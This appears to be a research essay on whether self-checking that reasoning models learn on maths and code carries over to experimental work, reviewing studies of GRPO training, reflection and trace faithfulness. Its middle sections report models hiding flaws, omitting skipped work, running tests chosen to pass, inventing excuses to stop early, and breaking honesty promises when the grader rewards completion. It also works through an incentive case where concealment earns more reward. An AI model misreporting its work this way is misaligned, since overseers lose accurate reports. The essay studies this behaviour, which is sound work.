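# Whether verification learned by reasoning models transfers to checking experimental work

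## What reasoning models learn to check, and what checking an experiment requires

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Much of that training uses mathematics and computer code, because a program can check the answers. During this training, the models learn to check their own work, which is usually called self-verification. They substitute a solution back into the original equation or work through a test case line by line, and sometimes they discard their earlier work.

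A new experiment's result can't be checked against a known answer, and an experiment can go wrong in ways that no test of its code would catch. The question is whether the checking a model learned on problems with known answers transfers to experiments.

### How the training works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it using a checker V(x, y), which returns 1 if the model's output y for a problem x is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of V over many problems. The checker is separate from the model and may be a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, or one that runs submitted code against unit tests, short programs that each check one expected behaviour.

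Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure in detail for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had gone through pre-training only, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages and books. Reinforcement learning alone turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, some of them with worked examples to imitate.)

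At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 outputs for every one of them. A program then scored the outputs. For mathematics it matched the final answer, and for programming problems it ran a set of test cases; a second reward of equal weight went to outputs that kept to the prescribed format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each output with the other fifteen for the same question:

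advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and format plays no part, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about base models. If a base model never reaches a right answer, reinforcement learning has no correct outputs to reinforce.

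The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, and Guo and colleagues put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. GRPO applies one advantage to every word of an output, so a sentence like "let me verify this" becomes more or less likely along with the answer, whether or not it contributed to that answer.

### What a check looks like in a trace

A trace is the reasoning that the model writes out. The simplest check in a trace is substitution. After solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and getting x = 2, the model puts 2 back in and gets 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. Another is to try a formula on a small case. If the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², the first three should add up to 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. With code, the model can rerun a test or write out what the test would do. Guo and colleagues print a sample trace from their training data in which the model plans a small dictionary class, writes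 "Let me test this logic", and goes through the example calls. "Apple" returns its definition, and "Banana" returns the message that no entry exists. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, so it did this test in prose without running any code.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how a model carries out one such check. They used DeepSeek's recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a single puzzle, CountDown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the trained model lists attempts and marks each "(not 28)" until it comes to 40 × 14 / 20 and writes "(this works)". The model has 576 attention heads, the components that let one position in a text draw on another. The researchers found 33 that drew on the earlier mention of the target number when the trace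 reached that number. Switching off as few as three of them disabled the verification, and the model then treated a correct solution much as it treats a failed one.

The model does check its result, but only by comparing it with a number in the prompt. In the example that Lee and colleagues print, the first attempt gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. The model correctly marks the result "(not 28)" but doesn't mention the arithmetic error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most reasoning tasks do not put an easily verifiable solution in the prompt.

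### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek's account made self-verification in reasoning models famous. The researchers had not taught the model how to reason, but during training it began to question its own work often, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one trace, it stops in the middle of an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts over. Guo and colleagues had three people draw up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them through training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues wrote in an early version that such behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement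 learning environment", and in a later revision that they "appeared to emerge organically".

The word count is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the rise may just come from longer outputs. The list includes "but" and "however", which turn up in any long text, and the outputs grew much longer during training. At step 8,200, very close to where the spikes in "wait" begin, the researchers doubled the maximum output length from about 33,000 tokens (word pieces) to about 66,000, and they report a jump in length at that point.

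A second problem is that the model already reflected on its work before reinforcement learning. Several groups had tried to reproduce the result with other base models and found reflective phrases there from the start, but none had looked at the one DeepSeek used. Liu and colleagues gave that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition questions, and it produced a fair amount of self-reflection. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and tries a new formula. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This is possible because reflection may be corrective, turning a wrong answer into a right one, or confirmatory, leaving the answer unchanged.

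In replications, too, the phrases and the behaviour don't always appear together. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one group that found self-reflection at epoch 0, the very start of training, and another whose model learned complex self-correction without ever using phrases like "wait, wait".

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on when reflection appears in training. The researchers tested 40 snapshots of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different points of pre-training, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. They gave the snapshots each problem with a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,", and checked whether the snapshots still reached the right answer. In one version another model had planted the error, and in the other the tested model had made it.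 Snapshots recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 pairings of snapshot and problem set, and from at least one of their own errors in 154 of 240. A 7-billion-parameter snapshot trained on 198 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards, already showed some reflection.

At least one recovery is a weak standard when a set holds up to 9,000 problems. The Essential AI researchers also counted every right answer after bad reasoning as reflection, even where the text contained no mention of an error. They supplied the "Wait," themselves, although in a separate test on one set the models recovered from some planted errors without it. The results on the models' own errors are the most relevant to checking. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the rate at which snapshots explicitly flagged a mistake correlated strongly with the amount of pre-training (0.75), but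 the rate at which they reached the right answer correlated only weakly (0.26). On a code task, the researchers also saw models point out their errors well before they could fix them.

This evidence makes "emergence" too strong a word for the DeepSeek result, because reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit the model had already learned in pre-training. It is less clear where in the pre-training data the habit came from. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned part of the habit from those answers.

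Pre-training text covers far more than mathematics and presumably includes people criticizing each other's studies. A reasoning model that catches a flaw in an experiment may therefore have learned to do so entirely from pre-training. To attribute the skill to RLVR, one has to compare the model before and after RLVR.

### Why an experiment is different

From here on, an "open-ended experiment" is a study whose conclusion an agent (a model that works with tools over many steps) cannot check against a reference answer or an automatic test. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, such a task has a true quality Q(x, y), but no V(x, y) that computes it. They count research among these tasks, along with summarising and creative writing. Developers can use a learned scoring model or a second language model in place of V, but the scores then reflect that judge's biases. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek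 encountered this problem when they rewarded outputs with a model of human preferences. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, and they used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

Some parts of an experiment can be checked automatically, such as whether the code runs and whether it passes unit tests. But the conclusion depends on things outside the code, and research on reasoning models itself includes examples of the common problems there.

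Leakage means that the training data contains test material, so the score partly measures memory. Guo and colleagues removed every text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter would miss a paraphrased question.

A new method looks better than it is when the baseline is badly set up. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0 on five mathematics benchmarks when they wrapped the questions in DeepSeek's prompt template and 38.2 with no template. Anyone who trains that model with the template and measures progress from 0.0 will credit the training with ability the model already had.

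A wrong metric measures something other than what the conclusion is about, as when researchers count the word "wait" to measure checking. A confound is another possible cause of the same result. For example, many researchers thought DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs were growing longer because it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so it penalises a long wrong answer less per word than a short one. The algorithm could therefore lengthen wrong answers without any gain in reflection.

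None of these would make a program crash. In an invented example, an agent trains a new image classifier and tests it on 10,000 images, without knowing that 1,200 of them are also in the training data. The classifier gets all 1,200 right, and 8,298 of the other 8,800. The method it has to beat was trained on separate data and scores 94.6% on both the 1,200 repeated images and the other 8,800.

| Test images | Number | Classifier correct | Classifier | Baseline |
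|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 1,200 | 1,200 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean | 8,800 | 8,298 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,498 | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The agent reports 95.0% and a gain of 0.4 points, but that gain is an artefact of the leak. On images it has never seen, the classifier is 0.3 points behind. That deficit is about 27 images, few enough to be chance, so a careful author would claim neither a gain nor a loss.

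Every unit test passes, as it should, because the code does what its author intended. The loader returns 10,000 images with their labels, the accuracy function divides 9,498 by 10,000 and gets 0.9498, and the saved classifier reproduces its predictions when reloaded. The mistake is in how the author interprets that accuracy.

### The four steps of a check

A check improves a piece of work only if the agent starts one, chooses one that could fail, recognises the flaw when the evidence appears, and changes the result or the claim. In CountDown, these steps almost merge because the prompt gives the target. Comparing the result with the target is the obvious test, a mismatch is easy to see, and the next attempt follows immediately. In the image example, each step can fail separately.

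The agent may write the report without ever starting a check, because nothing has crashed and 95.0% is about the score it was aiming for. A surprisingly bad score would probably have prompted it to recheck the data. The planted-error tests on pre-training snapshots mostly don't measure whether a model starts a check unprompted, since the researchers' "Wait," starts it.

Choosing a check that could fail can be hard. Suppose the agent retrains the classifier with a different random seed, then recomputes the accuracy from the saved predictions, and gets about 95.0% both times. These checks can catch other faults, such as a lucky run or a bug in the scoring, but they can't detect the leak. Searching for test images among the training images could have exposed it, although a search for byte-identical files would miss a resized copy, much as a ten-word filter misses a paraphrase.

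Suppose the agent runs the right search, and the output includes the line "1,200 matches". To recognise the flaw, the agent has to connect that line with the headline score. It could mistake the matches for duplicates within the test set, or decide that 12% of the images is too few to matter, without working out that 100% accuracy on those images is enough to turn a small deficit into a small lead.

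Last, the agent has to act on what it notices. It may write in its log that 1,200 test images overlap with the training data and that someone should look into it, but still submit a report with 95.0% in the first line. In RLVR on mathematics problems, a model that notices an error earns the reward only if it also corrects its answer, but in the experiment no checker compares the agent's log with its report.

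### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that checking transfers. Training on problems with checkers would have taught the agent a general habit, roughly "find out whether this is true before you say it", so the agent in the example looks for overlap unprompted and reports 94.3%. The second hypothesis is that checking stays limited to domains with checkers. The agent verifies its algebra and debugs its code as carefully as before, but never asks about the data. The third is that the form of checking transfers without its effect. The agent's log is full of "let me double-check", reruns and sanity tests, but the agent still reports a gain.

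The last two lead to the same wrong number, so telling them apart requires looking at the trace and at what the agent did, not just at the final report. The answer may also differ across the four steps. A model might carry over from mathematics a readiness to start checks but lack the judgement to choose good ones, because in mathematics the good check is often the obvious one.

"Performative" is a common word for empty checking, and it covers two different failures. In one, the model writes that it is verifying but would have given the same answer without that text. Lee and colleagues mention a growing body of work suggesting that written reasoning does not faithfully reflect a model's inner computation, though in their own puzzle the verdict did depend on a comparison they could locate and switch off. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close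 to an empty check in a model trained by reinforcement learning on a single problem. The model's traces contained programs, some apparently meant to validate a result in physics or chemistry, but it had no way to run them. In mathematics it also wrote out execution errors such as "Timed out" for programs that had never started. Li and colleagues note that such programs did not necessarily improve the reasoning.

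In the other sense, the check finds something but the finding does not influence the report. The log with its 1,200 overlapping images is an example. To detect the first failure, a researcher has to alter or remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To detect the second, they only have to compare the log with the report, and someone who reads the log will at least learn about the leak.

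## Arguments from training incentives for and against transfer

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, so how a developer assigns rewards gives some indication of the habits a model will bring to experimental work. People use this to argue both for and against transfer, and much of their disagreement comes from assuming different graders.

### The case for transfer

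Many of the checks that are useful in mathematics are general procedures. Working out a result a second way, trying a case with a known answer and checking whether a number has a plausible size help with measurements as well as integrals. An agent that has learned to try a small case first could test a new analysis on artificial data containing an effect it added itself. RLVR also covers many different problems, so training reinforces a habit that helps on most of them more than a trick that helps on one.

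These procedures don't require a reference answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), which describes a DeepSeek model that writes mathematical proofs, starts from the observation that people can find errors in a proof without a reference solution. It adds that a proof is more likely to be valid if a long search for errors turns up nothing. The same is at least partly true of experiments. Someone who doesn't know how accurate an image classifier should be can still discover that its test images are in the training data.

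The argument from pre-training is that transfer requires less of RLVR if the model has already learned from referee reports and disputes over failed replications how studies go wrong. RLVR would then only have to strengthen a general tendency to recheck, and the model could use what it learned in pre-training to identify problems such as leakage and confounds.

Training on code brings models even closer to experimental work. A coding agent reads logs, guesses at the cause of a failure, changes one thing and runs the program again. A researcher does the same when a training run crashes or its error rate stops falling. The resemblance is weaker when a run appears to succeed, because debugging usually starts from an error message or a failed test, and a leak of test data into the training set produces neither.

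Some heavy users of recent models find that the models' advice on software design has improved from one generation to the next. Because no program can score a design discussion, they conclude that skills from RLVR spread beyond the tasks with checkers. Others reply that developers probably grade such work using language models and written criteria, in which case the models learned the skill directly. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

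### What an outcome reward pays for

The case against transfer starts from the premise that, when training rewards final answers, a check increases the reward only if it corrects a wrong answer. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 70 right and then checks them all. It detects 80% of its 30 errors, which makes 24, and repairs half of those, which makes 12. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 70 right answers, and in half of those seven cases it spoils the answer, for an average loss of 3.5. Checking therefore adds 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 points and brings the score to 78.5. In general,

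gain = (1 − p) × d × r − p × f × s

where p is the share of answers that were right to begin with, d the share of errors detected, r the share of detected errors repaired, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of false alarms that spoil an answer.

If r is zero, the gain is negative however large d is, so a model that spots every error but repairs none gets less reward than one that never checks. The gain also shrinks as the model gets better at the problems. With these rates it reaches zero when p is about 89%, and above that checking loses more correct answers than it gains. Reinforcement learning would then discourage checking on easy problems, unless the model also learned to raise fewer false alarms.

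Training relies on the checker to identify which of the model's checks worked. Sceptics doubt that a habit shaped by that signal will stay useful where the signal is missing. They can point to evidence that rewarding correct answers teaches verification poorly even within mathematics. Shao and colleagues write that such training "does not naturally develop the models' ability to verify proof validity", and that the resulting models often call a proof valid despite obvious flaws. When they asked their own proof-writing model to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found errors.

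In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar failure, which they call "superficial self-reflection". They trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on rewards for correct answers. They trained a second version on the same rewards plus a reward for giving its own solutions the same score as the answer checker did. On five sets of mathematics problems, the first version scored its own solutions correctly 26.8% of the time and the second 74.5%.

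Part of that gap may come from practice with the scoring format, since a correct verdict had to match one of three exact scores and only the second version had trained on them. Answer rewards also encourage a model to catch slips partway through a solution, which is a different task from grading a finished solution on request. Still, if a model can get better at solving problems and remain this bad at judging its own solutions, there is little reason to assume that its judgement will extend to experiments.

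### When the grader reads only the report

Suppose a developer trains a model on open-ended experiments, and the grader is a person or a language model that sees only the final report and reads it inattentively. A report that omits a flaw in the experiment passes 80% of the time and receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, while a report that discloses the flaw receives 0.4. Concealing the flaw then has an expected reward of 0.8, twice the reward for disclosing it.

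If the earlier numbers hold for 100 experiments, 70 of which are sound at first, 78.5 are sound after checking. The agent detects 12 flaws that it can't repair. Another 9.5 remain undetected, including six that it misses and 3.5 that it introduces through false alarms. The exact checker in the table rewards only sound results.

| What the agent does | Sound results | Reward from an exact checker | Reward from the inattentive grader |
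|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 70 | 70 | 94.0 |
| Checks, repairs what it can, admits the rest | 78.5 | 78.5 | 90.9 |
| Checks, repairs what it can, hides the rest | 78.5 | 78.5 | 95.7 |

The exact checker gives a wrong answer no reward whether the model admits the flaw or hides it, so RLVR on mathematics gives the model no reason to hide its errors and no practice in disclosing them. With the inattentive grader, an agent that checks its work and admits its flaws gets less reward than one that never checks. Checking increases the reward only if the agent also hides the flaws it can't fix.

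This result depends on two invented numbers, the pass rate for hidden flaws and the credit for an admitted flaw. Concealment beats admission whenever the pass rate is higher than the credit, so the order would reverse if the grader let through fewer than 40% of hidden flaws. Honest checking overtakes not checking at a pass rate of about 65%. At a pass rate of 80%, the grader catches so few hidden flaws that the penalty for getting caught would have to be twice the full reward to make concealment and admission equally rewarding.

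The calculation also assumes that the grader never opens the log and that nobody learns later whether the result held up. Some results that nobody can judge today are easy to judge six months later, and a developer who used those outcomes in training would in effect lower the pass rate.

The developer sets both numbers, so the incentive to conceal is not a fixed feature of reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues changed this incentive by giving the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the model's assessment of its own proof a weight of 0.24. Under this rule, a worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately. The rule depends on a verifier that can recognise a bad proof, which they first trained on scores from mathematicians.

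Making the model its own grader instead weakens the incentive to check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything it writes. The model can raise its reward by doing better work or by giving itself higher marks, and training does not favor better work. In the table, this corresponds to a pass rate approaching 100%, where an agent that never checks already earns the maximum reward.

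### Apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks current models already show the effects of bad grading. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a model's tendency to seek to appear to have performed well, across many kinds of task and possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

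Several of his examples involve research. He asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that models which learn "A is B" often can't answer questions about B, and to test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. He also had models build a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, and the questions in the first version gave away an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and reported no problem. It named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. When he or a reviewing model pointed out that an experiment didn't follow the instructions, the agent was often reluctant to remove it and justified keeping it, for instance by calling it a control.

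In the dataset case, the model could recognise the flaw but did not volunteer it. Greenblatt also reports, with less confidence, a failure at an earlier stage, in which the models seemed reluctant to run tests that might expose a flaw in their own work. They tended to run narrow unit tests that were likely to pass instead of trying the whole system, even when he explicitly asked them to try it. He guesses that failing tests were associated with low rewards in training. If he is right, the models have learned something close to the table's first row, where the agent earns 94 points by not looking.

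This is all one person's experience, without counts or a control group. Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he gives models very difficult tasks and often leaves them running for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. He often can't tell whether a model is unwilling to report a flaw or unable to see it, and he doesn't think the models are being deliberately deceptive.

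Anthropic has since released newer models, and he expected improvement. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both estimates are for tasks about as hard for future models as his were for the earlier models. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work where experts disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

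### Reflexes or pursuit of reward

Some people who recognise the behaviour dispute the word "seeking". They consider it a reflex, a habit that earned rewards in training and now appears whether or not it serves a purpose. A model pursuing approval should stop overselling once it learns that the user dislikes overselling and will look at the work. In their experience, Opus readily agrees that the user dislikes it and then does it again.

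Greenblatt's position is closer to this than his term suggests, since he attributes much of the behaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that happened to do well in training. Others think he understates the case and that the models are trying to produce whatever training would have rewarded. His attempts to stop Opus 4.5 from finishing early could support either reading. It still stopped early despite strict instructions and an exit checklist, which looks like a reflex. But it also invented new excuses to get round the checklist, including nonexistent time limits, and a fixed habit would not obviously do that.

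*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI that separates the two ideas more cleanly. The team took snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

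The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A pure reflex would not depend on beliefs about the grader, and this dependence grew during reinforcement learning.

This shows that training can make a model pursue reward, but it doesn't settle whether reward-seeking explains what Greenblatt saw. His models came from a different company and had been through all of their training, including the parts meant to make them honest. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting, so the same model could pursue a grader's approval on a task that looks like an exam and merely show leftover habits in conversation. They point out that a reward-seeking model has nothing to anchor its behaviour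 where no grader exists. Most open-ended experiments would have no grader.

Another reply accepts the examples but questions how bad they are. People who consider current models fairly well aligned stress that the models generally admit their mistakes when someone asks directly, and Greenblatt agrees that they do. A researcher who knows what to ask can then recover much of what the report left out, but asking helps less with flaws that nobody thought to ask about.

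### Predictions for the four steps

The incentive arguments let us derive predictions for each step from the three hypotheses about transfer. They also suggest that an agent might keep running checks that no longer catch errors, because training has taught it to look successful.

| Step | Checking transfers | Checking stays tied to checkers | Training taught apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a check | Unprompted, even when the result looks good | After a crash, a failed test or another clear signal | Often, if the check will look good in the report |
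| Choosing one that could fail | Suited to the experiment, such as a search for leaked test data | Familiar ones, such as unit tests and reruns | Mostly ones that are likely to pass |
| Recognising the flaw | About as well as in mathematics | Poorly, without a target to compare with | Well enough, at least when someone asks |
| Changing the result or the claim | Repairs the flaw or weakens the claim | Does so if it has recognised the flaw | Plays the flaw down or leaves it out |

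The clearest difference between the last two columns is how the agent should respond when asked whether anything is wrong with its work. Asking should help little if the agent can't recognise flaws without a checker, but if it has learned to keep quiet about them, asking should get it to disclose them, as it did with Greenblatt's dataset. The next test would be to tell the agent that the grader rewards admitting flaws. This should lead an agent that is pursuing reward to start disclosing them, while an agent that keeps quiet out of fixed habit should carry on as before.

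## Trace analyses on problems with known answers

A model's checking can carry over to experiments only to the extent that it works on mathematics and code. On problems with known answers, researchers can score every answer a model considers along the way and see whether its checks caught errors, missed them or replaced right answers with wrong ones.

### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do once they have an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model then marked every line that contained a possible final answer. It only had to recognise a line that gave the quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. People reviewed 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

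The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right answer to a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised the model's accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

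The 2% figure makes the checks look worse than they are. A model that is right the first time has nothing to correct, but each time it confirms its answer, it adds a confirmatory reflection to the count. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 70 of 100 problems and its last answer on 73. It has corrected at least 3 of its 30 errors, or 10%, which is still poor. The count also leaves out any error the model corrected before its first candidate answer, such as an algebra slip it fixed two lines later.

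The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, they reached a first answer early and then rechecked it at length. On AIME they spent more of the trace getting to a first answer. The incentive calculation in the previous section suggested that false alarms would lead reinforcement learning to discourage checking on easy problems. That hasn't happened, probably because most of these checks don't change the answer, so they don't reduce accuracy, and the reward doesn't penalise extra text.

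Confirmatory reflections may still be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues selected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two smaller models on these sets, each of which had 28 million tokens. The models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one, even though their training set covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that the repeated passes show a model several routes to the same solution. If so, a model that learns from such traces would make better first attempts at an experiment but would hardly get better at catching its own mistakes.

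*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked at the verification phase that often follows a finished answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones. In most cases the verification repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed an error.

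The researchers did find some checks that worked. In one geometry problem, the text gave a quadrilateral an area of 288, but the coordinates in the diagram's code gave the whole triangle around it an area of only 81. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction, worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing, and started over. Chen and colleagues found that models rarely explained why an attempt had failed, as DeepSeek-R1 did here. A language model labelled most of their 277,534 reasoning steps, and it agreed less well with experts on the rarer kinds of reflection, so the exact frequencies are uncertain.

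Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace off just after that answer. They instructed the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened if it had proceeded differently, and adjust its strategy, with examples of each. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers. The models could evidently solve many of these problems but didn't recheck them effectively without help. However, Chen and colleagues already knew that all 62 answers were wrong, so the test couldn't show whether the prompt would also make the models change right answers to wrong ones. In an open-ended experiment, nobody knows beforehand which results are wrong.

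### The cost of reconsidering

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured how often reconsidering spoils a right answer. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They gathered more than a million traces from snapshots saved during training. GPT-4o marked the traces in which a model dropped one strategy for another, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

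These changes of strategy occurred in about 6.31% of traces and usually went with lower accuracy. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a change and 16.44% of those without. That comparison is confounded because more than four in five of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. In mathematics alone, the model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank to about 8 percentage points.

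Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may switch because its attempt is already failing. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that these changes became more useful during training, as they should have if reinforcement learning were teaching the models when to reconsider. The models were small, and training lasted only 1,000 steps at most. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 but report its rate of strategy changes as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so that result is weak evidence.

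In a second experiment, they let a model finish, then ran it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500 this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Because the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with, the two rates were almost the same, at about 23% each. In the terms of the earlier formula,

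gain = 0.678 × 0.233 − 0.322 × 0.228 ≈ 0.085

or about 8.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that was right more than half the time would lose accuracy by reconsidering. A stronger model would probably spoil fewer right answers, but researchers have to measure that rate before they can say whether extra checking helps. On crosswords, where repairs and losses nearly balanced, the gain was only 0.45 points.

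### Whether the written check affects the answer

All of these counts use answers that appear in the text, but a model may have settled on its answer long before then. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find out when a model settles on its answer. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict which of four multiple-choice options the model would eventually pick, based on its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The second was forced answering, in which they cut the trace off partway and made the model choose at once. For the third, another language model read the trace up to the same point and judged whether the text already indicated a final answer.

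Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the probe can predict the answer well before a reader can. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over a trace. The measure is close to 0 when the two rise together. They used two question sets, MMLU-Redux, which is mostly easy and largely tests recall in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has hard, graduate-level science questions.

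| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The written reasoning followed the model's internal state much more closely on the hard questions, so not all long reasoning is theatre. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, which still scored 0.227 on the hard set.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final choice with more than 90% confidence from the start, and its prediction never changed. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's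 prediction changed.

Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred about half as often per step in traces where the probe was highly confident from start to finish. These moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, which may also explain why d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy in traces with a change of strategy. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between written reconsiderations and jumps in the probe's prediction. The reconsideration tended to come after the jump in some combinations of model and question set, and before it in others.

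A check can be real even if the probe reading stays steady. Suppose a model is 95% sure that x = 2, substitutes it into the equation and finds that it fits. Its confidence barely moves, but the check was real if a mismatch would have changed the answer. To find out whether it would have, researchers have to change the check or the work it examines.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this one reasoning step at a time. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there and asked for the final result. They then compared the probability P of the model's original final answer with the true step in place and with the altered one. They did this first with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the model needs the step, and then with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer without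 their support. The score averages the two differences:

score = ½ × (|P(true step) − P(altered step)| with earlier steps intact + |P(true step) − P(altered step)| with earlier steps altered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is then (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205. The step matters little when everything before it is right but a great deal when something earlier has gone wrong, as a good check should.

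Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

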